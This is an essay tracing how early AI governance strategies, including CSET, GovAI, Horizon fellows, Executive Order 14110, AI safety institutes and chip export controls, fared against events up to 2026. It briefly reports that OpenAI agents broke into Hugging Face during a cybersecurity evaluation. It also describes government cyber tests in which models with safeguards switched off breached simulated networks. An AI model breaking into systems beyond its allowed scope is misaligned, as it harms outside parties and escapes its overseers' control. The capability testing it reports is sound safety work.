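# How the AI Governance Strategies of 2018–2021 Fared Against Later Events

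## What AI governance researchers expected between 2018 and 2021

AI governance is the study and practice of making good decisions about artificial intelligence. It covers the laws, company policies, technical standards and international agreements that affect how people build and use AI systems. A neighbouring field, AI safety, studies the technical problem of building systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Between 2018 and 2021, a small group of researchers and funders worried that far more capable systems could cause catastrophes, and wrote down how they expected governance work to make those catastrophes less likely. This was before ChatGPT, before the EU had an AI law and before any government had opened an office to test advanced models.

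These researchers defined AI governance broadly. In *AI Governance* (2018), an early research agenda for the field, the political scientist Allan Dafoe described its subject as how humanity can best manage the move to advanced AI, meaning systems much more capable and dangerous than those of the day. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 post from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early work, gives a more concrete list: norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions, including those outside government. That definition covers a company's internal pledges as well as statutes.

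### Who worked on it

Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford in 2018. According to GovAI, it succeeded two earlier groups, one at Yale and one at Oxford, and was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. In a May 2018 podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe said the centre had "almost a dozen" people. He expected a much more substantial research community within two years. GovAI's 2020 annual report lists nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators, so the core had hardly grown, although some of the affiliates by then worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and a new think tank in Washington.

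That think tank was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), by far the field's largest investment. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch it in January 2019, which Georgetown announced in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and the founding staff included former officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought that national-security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race, and that well-informed advisers could correct this. It also worried that such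 a think tank might attract regulation too early.

Two more grants in 2021 brought CSET's total from Open Philanthropy to about $102 million. GovAI had received nearly $3 million from the foundation by July 2022, according to the entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* in an effective altruism community wiki. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because Open Philanthropy also made general grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, and some of that money supported governance work.

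From 2015 to the end of 2020, the foundation made 37 grants at least partly to support AI governance. Luke Muehlhauser, who led this grantmaking, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that he had struggled to find enough grants worth making, so money was not the main constraint. Very few people shared the foundation's longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Most of the governance grants therefore went to people who, as far as he knew, did not hold that view and in some cases may never have heard of it.

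AI companies also employed policy researchers, who wrote papers with academics. Researchers at OpenAI led *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could make their safety claims easier to check. GovAI counted nine of its researchers and affiliates among the report's 59 authors. Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI and five co-authors wrote *The Windfall Clause* (2020), which proposed that AI developers commit in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits.

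Estimates of the field's size vary with what the estimator counted. Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, guessed that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for the very long term. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* gives a mean estimate of 151 full-time staff in governance and strategy for 2022, with a range of 51 to 359. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts non-technical safety work at about 100 full-time staff in 2022 and 500 in 2025. The 2025 number is based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and a good deal of intuition. About 85 of the 500 people work at the British and American AI safety institutes and the European AI Office, none of which existed in 2021, so part of the field's apparent growth is in government.

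### Theories of impact and their links

A theory of impact explains the steps, or causal path, by which a piece of work should lead to a better outcome. For governance work, the path has five steps, and all of them are present in the case of the Nunn–Lugar Act, which Open Philanthropy used to open its 2020 post. This US law paid for securing and dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart.

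1. Asset: somebody builds a thing that a decision-maker could use, such as a report, a trained expert or a reputation. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, and Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on control of the Soviet arsenal.
2. Access: the asset reaches a person with power. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting at which the authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.
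3. Decision: that person acts differently. The senators introduced a bill later the same year, and Carter helped to draft it.
4. Durability: the decision survives elections, lobbying and changes of mind. The programme went through several revisions, grew to cover other weapons and other countries, and was still reporting results in 2013.
5. Lower risk: the world becomes safer. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

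A path can fail at any step, and success at one step is weak evidence that the next will succeed. For example, a law may pass but last only two years, or it may last but regulate the wrong thing.

Even in the nuclear case, the report's influence is uncertain. Nunn later said that it had an "astounding effect" on senators. But Carter and Perry write, in a book passage that Open Philanthropy quotes in a footnote, that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The report may have hastened a law that was coming anyway. The same doubt about what would have happened without the work applies to most claims of influence in AI policy.

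Few people in AI governance could work directly on the fifth link, so most pursued intermediate goals, such as a law or an institution, that they expected to improve the final outcome. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and found very little consensus on which ones would do more good than harm. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* later asked 229 people how they would feel about funding for 53 such goals, and 107 replied.

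### Three pictures of advanced AI

Dafoe's 2018 agenda consists mostly of questions, sorted into three clusters: the technical landscape (what AI can do, how fast it will improve, how hard it is to make safe), AI politics (what firms, governments and publics will do in pursuit of their interests) and ideal governance (what institutions people would build if they could cooperate). To show why the questions were urgent, he asked readers to suppose that a year later a leading lab saw a way to reach superhuman abilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. He then asked what advice anyone could give the lab or its government.

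He named four sources of catastrophe:

- totalitarian rule that surveillance and autonomous weapons make very hard to overturn
- war between great powers, perhaps nuclear
- superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values
- a slower loss, in which competition forces everyone to give up what they value in order to keep up

Dafoe thought that good institutions were close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. He deliberately did not say what the field as a whole, then a dozen people, should work on first.

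*AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (Dafoe, 2020) distinguished three perspectives on what advanced AI will be like. A reader's choice among them largely determines whom to try to influence.

In the superintelligence perspective, best known from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the main concern is an AI agent far more intelligent than any human, which might arise quickly as a system improves itself. If this perspective is right, a handful of organisations matter more than everyone else, and the priority is to help the groups most likely to build such a system have the best possible culture, safety expertise and organisation.

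In the ecology perspective, AI is a large and varied population of systems rather than a single agent. Some may resemble agents, and others services or corporations. Together or with people, they could exceed human abilities in important tasks without a single moment when a machine takes over.

Most economists and policy analysts are closest to the general-purpose-technology perspective, which treats AI as a technology like steam power or electricity. On this view, even unremarkable AI could change wages, market structure, surveillance and the military balance. Dafoe's examples included nuclear deterrence. Better sensors and image analysis might reveal where missile submarines are, and a state that fears losing its means of retaliation is more dangerous in a crisis.

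Dafoe called many of these dangers structural. The combustion engine, for example, brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and it is hard to name anyone who could have prevented them by behaving better. A strategy confined to AI labs is of little use to someone who expects structural risks, because the people they need to reach are spread across ministries, regulators, armed forces and universities. On this view, existing institutions both cause the problem and provide the means of dealing with it.

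Dafoe gave weight to all three perspectives and recommended a portfolio. He wanted the field to become a "Metropolis" with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, and warned against an isolated "Island". The field's projects divided along the lines of the three perspectives. Work on company culture or windfall pledges makes most sense if a few firms will control the decisive systems, while work on technical standards and EU law is more promising if AI spreads through the whole economy.

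A year later Muehlhauser offered a more specific guess about who would make the most consequential decisions about AI. He called the period in which people would make them "AI crunch time", and thought that if one came this century it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He guessed that the decision-makers would be technology and security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, along with leading technology firms and perhaps some semiconductor companies. He named Google, Microsoft and Amazon as examples of leading firms, but not OpenAI.

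### How research was supposed to matter

Dafoe's essay also explains the purpose of research with a two-stage "asset-decision model". In the first stage, researchers build assets, which include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that get advisers a hearing. In the second, someone facing an important decision, such as an AI researcher, activist, chief executive, general or head of state, uses those assets to decide well.

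Dafoe favored a field-building model of AI governance research over a product model. On the product model, research is funded to get a written answer to a specific question, much as COVID-19 vaccine research was funded to get a vaccine. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from the effects on the people and institutions involved, as researchers gain competence and standing, newcomers get training, and some of them move into useful jobs. Dafoe estimated that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the written product.

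He gave no calculation for that figure, and he qualified it by saying that written answers would become more valuable as particular problems grew urgent and well defined, for example when someone had to draft a new institution's constitution. He also thought that a funder who wanted to build the field might still do best to emphasise good research, just as governments award science grants on merit and get the wider benefits as a by-product.

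If the estimate is roughly right, counting adopted proposals misses most of what the researchers produced, and looking at where the researchers went to work is more informative. GovAI reports that its alumni took jobs in government, at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and at think tanks including CSET and RAND. But the estimate also makes failure hard to recognise, because it is difficult to tell whether an expert who is still waiting for the right moment will ever get one.

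Dafoe's two-stage model ends when a decision is made. He did discuss access, which was one of his reasons for wanting trusted experts in place before a crisis, but the model doesn't cover what happens when the next government cancels a good decision. Several of the field's apparent successes later ran into this problem.

### The main causal paths

| Path | How it should reduce risk | Text and date |
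|---|---|---|
| Experts in reserve | Trained and trusted people advise whoever faces the key decision | Dafoe, September 2020 |
| Advice to security officials | Officials who understand accidents and arms races choose safer policies | Open Philanthropy on CSET, January 2019 |
| Semiconductor research | Knowledge of the chip supply chain gives governments policy options | Muehlhauser, July 2021 |
| Technical standards | International standards carry safety practices across borders | Clarke, January 2022 |
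| EU law | Companies and governments elsewhere follow EU rules | Clarke, January 2022 |
| International control | States limit dangerous competition in AI research | Dafoe, September 2020 |
| Company culture | The likeliest builders of superintelligence acquire better habits and expertise | Dafoe, September 2020 |
| Windfall pledges | Firms promise early to share extreme profits, so they have less reason to race | *The Windfall Clause*, 2020, in GovAI's annual report |
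| Checkable claims | Outsiders verify what developers say, so cutting corners pays less | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, 2020, in GovAI's annual report |
| Industry bodies | Companies share norms, for instance on publishing research open to misuse | Clarke, January 2022 |

Some of these texts argue for a path at length, while others barely mention one. Clarke, for example, writes only a few words each about standards and the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU.

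Clarke's overview also falls just outside 2018–2021, as it appeared on 18 January 2022, but it describes work already under way and so is good evidence of what the field was doing in 2021. The survey of intermediate goals ran in October and November 2022 and is included because it recorded opinion in the field before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) is a later literature review that sorts the earlier work by actors, the levers they hold and the ways others might influence them. It helps in finding that work, but it isn't evidence of what people expected at the time.

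### Timeline, 2022–2026

- 7 October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
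- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- 1–2 November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- 21–22 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
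- 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's executive order.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit; the United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign its declaration.
- 3 June 2025: The US Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
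- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completes the conversion of its capped-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200 chips to approved customers in China.
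- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.

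## Preparing experts before a crisis, and the policy opening of 2023

Dafoe wrote in 2020 that any attempt to write a usable plan for advanced AI many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail", because too much would depend on the technology and politics of the moment. He still recommended planning. People who have worked through a problem can adapt what they learned to the situation that arises, and if they have earned a reputation along the way, someone in power may listen to them.

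Dafoe's example was the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch of their consequences helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that only global control could prevent a very dangerous arms race. But the outcome three decades later depended on things Wells could not have foreseen, such as espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities of Truman and Stalin. The most serious plan was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which in Dafoe's judgement relied on the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, almost scuttled it. Bernard Baruch, who took the American proposal to the United Nations, then distorted it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concluded that the world would need experts on many subjects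 who could adapt their knowledge quickly and were trusted by the people "in the room".

The effort failed. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and tested its own bomb in 1949, even though Oppenheimer and Bush were about as well prepared, and as close to power, as advisers ever are. The case supports Dafoe's view that experts are necessary, but gives little reason to think they are enough.

Muehlhauser's precedent, the Nunn–Lugar Act, turned out better. In the Open Philanthropy post, he used it only as an example of technology governance with a very large effect, and he conceded that the foundation might never fund anything as valuable. A Democrat and a Republican sponsored the act, which put the programme into law.

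Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* turned the idea into career advice. Given the disagreement over intermediate goals, he suggested that newcomers build credibility "over many years of dedicated service" while waiting for it to become clearer which goals to pursue. If an AI crunch time came, he thought it would probably last between 2 and 15 years, though he added in a footnote that many of the most important decisions might come before it. He recommended a new Open Philanthropy fellowship that would place people who knew little about policymaking in Washington.

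John Kingdon's 1984 book on how the US government sets its agenda offers a theory of this kind of waiting. It describes three separate streams: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists develop over years, and politics, meaning elections and the public mood. Occasionally the three come together and a policy window opens. People with a finished proposal can then attach it to a current problem, but they have to act before attention moves on. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the open letters of the following spring opened such a window for AI. In 2023, most of the people Muehlhauser was advising had barely begun their careers, and 2025, the earliest start he thought likely for a crunch time, was still two years away.

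### How advisers reached Washington

The people who mattered most in 2023 had entered government in mid-career. Jason Matheny left Georgetown's CSET for the Biden White House in March 2021 and held several senior posts there until June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show how he brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows federal agencies to borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it monthly. Buchanan then helped write the administration's AI policy, including its limits on chip exports to China.

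Jeff Alstott had a similar career. He was a programme manager at IARPA, Matheny's former agency, and according to VentureBeat he and Matheny worked together at the White House science office and the National Security Council before moving to RAND, a large think tank. Matheny became RAND's chief executive. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity.

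The fellowship that Muehlhauser had advertised brought in younger people. Remco Zwetsloot and his colleagues first ran it as consultants to Open Philanthropy, then set up a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022. Open Philanthropy provided nearly $3 million for the first group. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year placements.

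In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which listed where the fellows worked. Three senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, were leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth fellow had joined Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI while Blumenthal was proposing a licensing regime for advanced AI. Others worked at the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and two congressional committees. Within two years of Muehlhauser's post, the field had people in most of the offices where federal AI law was likely to start.

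In the article, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic included the $30 million it gave OpenAI in 2017 and an early investment in Anthropic by its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian objected to the fellows' presumed priorities, fearing that attention to speculative catastrophes would crowd out bias, misinformation and privacy. Raji added that a licensing regime would entrench the companies that could afford to comply.

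Zwetsloot replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not steer them to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. Both pointed to older schemes that pay for technical fellows in Congress, such as TechCongress. Industry money had also reached the executive branch. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had indirectly paid the chief of staff of the White House science office. The replies slightly oversimplify the issue of screening. According to a foundation document from August 2022, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also valued ideological diversity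 and expected no particular worldview.

The critics and the defenders agreed that Congress had very few staff who understood the technology, which helps explain why access came so easily. But it is hard to find a decision that a fellow changed. Young's office said that its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, which did not become law in that Congress. Offices under press scrutiny have good reason to play down a junior employee's influence, so this is weak evidence either way. The fellowship looks better as a way of building a reserve of experts. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation written for donors, reports that every fellow who completed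 the programme stayed in policy or public service.

### Executive Order 14110

The clearest case of a prepared proposal becoming policy involves Alstott. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND later confirmed the email to Politico and said the document was not final. Five months later he testified before a Senate subcommittee. *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) lists three witnesses, two of whom, Alstott and CSET's Dewey Murdick, worked for institutions with large Open Philanthropy grants.

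Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, asked the government to take six steps:

- make owners of very large computing clusters (for example, more than 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them and check who uses them for big training runs
- require strict security for frontier models, with a suggested threshold of more than 10^26 operations
- have independent assessors examine those models before, during and after training, with the option of holding back unsafe ones
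- create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems
- make sellers of gene synthesis services and machines identify their customers
- screen synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences

The threshold in the second item counts the operations used to train a model, where an operation is one arithmetical step, such as a multiplication. According to Alstott, 10^26 was several times more than anyone had used for an earlier system. The threshold would therefore have applied only to the next generation of models and affected very few developers.

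President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 six weeks after the hearing. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report their largest training runs to the government and share safety test results. The reporting threshold for general models was 10^26 operations.

The fullest account of RAND's role comes from an opponent, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, who wrote to Matheny in September 2024 demanding details. His letter cites a December 2023 Politico report that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting rules. RAND's spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND was helping.

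Cruz also overstated his case when he wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted outside assessors and a way to hold back an unsafe model, but the order made companies hand over their own test results and gave no official the power to stop a release. Much of the rest of the letter, which presents the order as a censorship scheme, has little to do with what RAND proposed.

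Even so, the drafts are about as direct a link between an asset and a decision as policy historians usually find. As with Ash Carter's part in drafting the Nunn–Lugar bill, it is unclear how much would have happened anyway. The White House had announced in July, before Alstott testified, that it was preparing an order, and former colleagues of Matheny and Alstott worked there. Without RAND there would very probably still have been an order, but it might have lacked the compute threshold or set it at a different level. The threshold has outlasted the order, since California's transparency law, SB 53, also defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations.

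Alstott's testimony may also have damaged experts' credibility. He told the senators that existing models could already help non-state actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that warnings about AI-designed pathogens left some decision-makers more alarmed than was justified. When later studies found only limited risks from the models of the time, advocates who had relied on the topic lost credibility. Leicht names nobody, but the testimony fits his description. Credibility was one of the assets Dafoe wanted experts to build, and some of them may have used theirs up too early, in 2023.

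### The British taskforce

Britain moved faster and built something more substantial. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. In June it appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published an essay on the dangers of racing towards very powerful AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, during the Bletchley summit and about seven months after it was announced.

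People from the governance field were prominent in the taskforce. Jade Leung, who had helped build GovAI with Dafoe and then led governance work at OpenAI, joined it and became the institute's chief technology officer. Politico's October article claimed that researchers close to effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The article gave no details, and testing models is not the same as regulating them. Still, the asset-decision model predicts careers much like Leung's, in which a researcher gains expertise in a small academic centre, gains more inside a company, and is available when a government suddenly needs someone to run tests.

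Preparation deserves only part of the credit. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety and had money to spend on it. The field supplied people who could start work within weeks.

### What later governments kept

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the federal reporting duty after less than fifteen months. Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra of RAND had warned in April 2024, in a paper that Cruz quoted against them, that the order "could be overturned by a new president", and had urged Congress to consider permanent legislation. Congress had not passed any. The AI order therefore rested on one president's signature, whereas Congress had established the Nunn–Lugar programme in law. Those who took that programme as their precedent had repeated the briefing and drafting but had not secured the legislation that made it last.

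The US AI Safety Institute survived in a weaker form. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new remit was to be industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing, concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist burdensome regulation by other governments. Testing continued, and by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released, according to Goldman (2026) in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*.

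The centre's funding was another weakness. In January 2026, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although the leading American companies build most of the models that need testing.

The British institute survived a change of government in July 2024. That December, Leicht found that Labour had mostly kept the Conservatives' commitments on AI safety. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but continued its work on dangerous capabilities.

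Comparing laws with institutes, Leicht argued that binding rules create organised opposition early because they impose burdens at once, while their benefits lie in the future. An institute, he said, provokes much less resistance and can build authority for the next policy opening. He thought advocates would have done better to use the 2023 opening to fund and protect institutes, and he warned that the American one was in danger because it had arrived together with a contested executive order. Events in 2025 supported this concern. His argument also depended on risks growing fairly smoothly, with visible warnings before the worst dangers, so that there would be another opening.

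### Whether anyone was ready in 2026

The next policy opening came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. In Britain the response came from the AI Security Institute, which had been preparing for this and had followed AI's cyber abilities since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and poorly defended company network.

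The AI Security Institute then built harder tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated corporate network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the result shows what the models can do under favourable conditions.

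Few governments could have run that test, which is good evidence of capacity. But the pace of progress surprised the testers. Zero Energy took five months to build and secure, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that officials had not expected a solution until the following year, Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. Progress had also outpaced earlier forecasts. In November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. An expert body that needs five months to build a test will struggle to stay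 useful if models improve this quickly.

Mythos led officials in Washington to change their minds after three years of advice had not. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said in May that officials were studying an order under which companies would release models only after they had "been proven safe", a process he compared to drug approval. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called it a 180-degree turn. CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The administration was talking about cyberwarfare rather than extinction, and there is no sign that the field's advisers persuaded it. But they had left it the 2023 institute, now called CAISI, so officials could expand a testing programme instead of creating one.

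The agency had no stable leadership. In April, the month of the Mythos announcement, Collin Burns, a former member of Anthropic's technical staff, became director and lost the post within days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. It had also hired several former Biden officials, which Goldman thinks may have soured relations further. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 21 July 2026).

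Also in July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The field had been training people for this sort of event since 2018, but the federal body best suited to explain it was losing its second director in four months. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation, and members of Congress began asking why the federal centre had stopped publishing its own reports on the safety of AI systems.

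By then many of the people with relevant experience had left government. Most of Biden's senior AI advisers had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies, according to Pirate Wires. On Dafoe's model they were still assets, since an expert at a university can return to government, but they lacked the trust of the people now in power. An AI adviser who had worked in Trump's White House told Statecraft that formal rank counted for little there, and that influence went to whoever others thought would say something helpful. This was encouraging for experts in general, but an adviser whose last job was in the Biden administration or at Anthropic started at a disadvantage. Dafoe had named trusted access as a requirement without considering that winning one government's trust might make the next government distrust an expert.

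In the autumn, control of AI policy moved closer to the president. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* on 5 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would take over the AI portfolio and lead a task force on the technology's risks and opportunities. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to transfer three senior officials to the White House from the testing centre, which had been renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

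Some critics fear that the move would lead officials to soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others expect that a testing body near the president would get more attention and perhaps more money. In November the centre still had only an acting director, who also runs its parent institute. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report, so its findings are due around the beginning of February 2027.

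## Semiconductor research and the US export controls

The CSET staff who joined the Biden administration in 2021 had spent two years studying how China gets its computer chips. In October 2022 the administration barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Some of the people who had worked on CSET's reports went on to design the rule, so its path from research to policy is the easiest to trace in this field. The rule went well beyond what the reports had recommended.

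### Why chips are a point of control

Software is hard to keep inside a country. Flynn (2020) pointed out in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* that companies publish most general-purpose AI software for free, so an export ban would mainly hurt American research. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods and a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model. Older chips are a poor substitute. Khan (2019) wrote in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* that training a leading system on less advanced chips could cost orders of magnitude more.

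Few companies can make the best chips, and fewer can make the machines needed to produce them. The scarcest are photolithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost more than $100 million each and are required for the newest chips. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan made the next best kind, argon fluoride immersion machines. Khan thought China was very unlikely to build a competitive photolithography industry within a decade. Smuggling the machines would also be difficult, because they fill rooms, break easily and usually need the supplier's help to install.

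### What CSET recommended

Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding in this period, according to the Washington Examiner. In his 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser, who investigated the grants, listed Khan's supply-chain analysis among work that had probably improved the odds of a good outcome slightly, though he had some doubt about whether the effect was good. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he named CSET's semiconductor research as especially informative, along with forecasts of AI progress and a book by the economist Robin Hanson.

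The research culminated in two reports published in January 2021. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan 2021) identified where in the industry the United States and its allies had the most leverage. The companion brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), set out how to use that leverage and in what order to act.

Khan recommended that governments first restrict the equipment, materials and software that Chinese chip factories (fabs) buy from abroad. Officials would deny licences by default, because they usually approved them under case-by-case review. China would then keep depending on imported chips, which the United States and its allies could refuse to sell to the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and human-rights violators. Khan wanted ordinary commercial customers to still be able to buy chips, partly because private Chinese spending on American and allied chips ran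 to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with about $15 billion in Chinese state subsidies for the domestic industry.

Flynn had given another reason for starting with equipment. When US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for China's TaihuLight supercomputer, China used its own instead. The machine was the fastest in the world for two years, and the Chinese chip industry earned money and experience that would otherwise have gone to Intel. Flynn expected a ban on AI chips to have the same result if equipment was not banned first.

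The brief also estimated how much different limits would raise China's computing costs. The industry names each generation of chips by a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. If controls kept China from making chips at 16 nm and below, the best chips it could still make would cost about five times as much as the 5 nm chips then at the frontier to do the same work. A limit at 45 nm would raise that to 25 times as much, but China already had many factories at that level.

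Only one page dealt directly with the dangers of advanced AI. It proposed that sellers report who was buying AI chips and in what quantities. Allied governments could then cut off developers whose unsafe practices might start a "race to the bottom".

### From the reports to the rule

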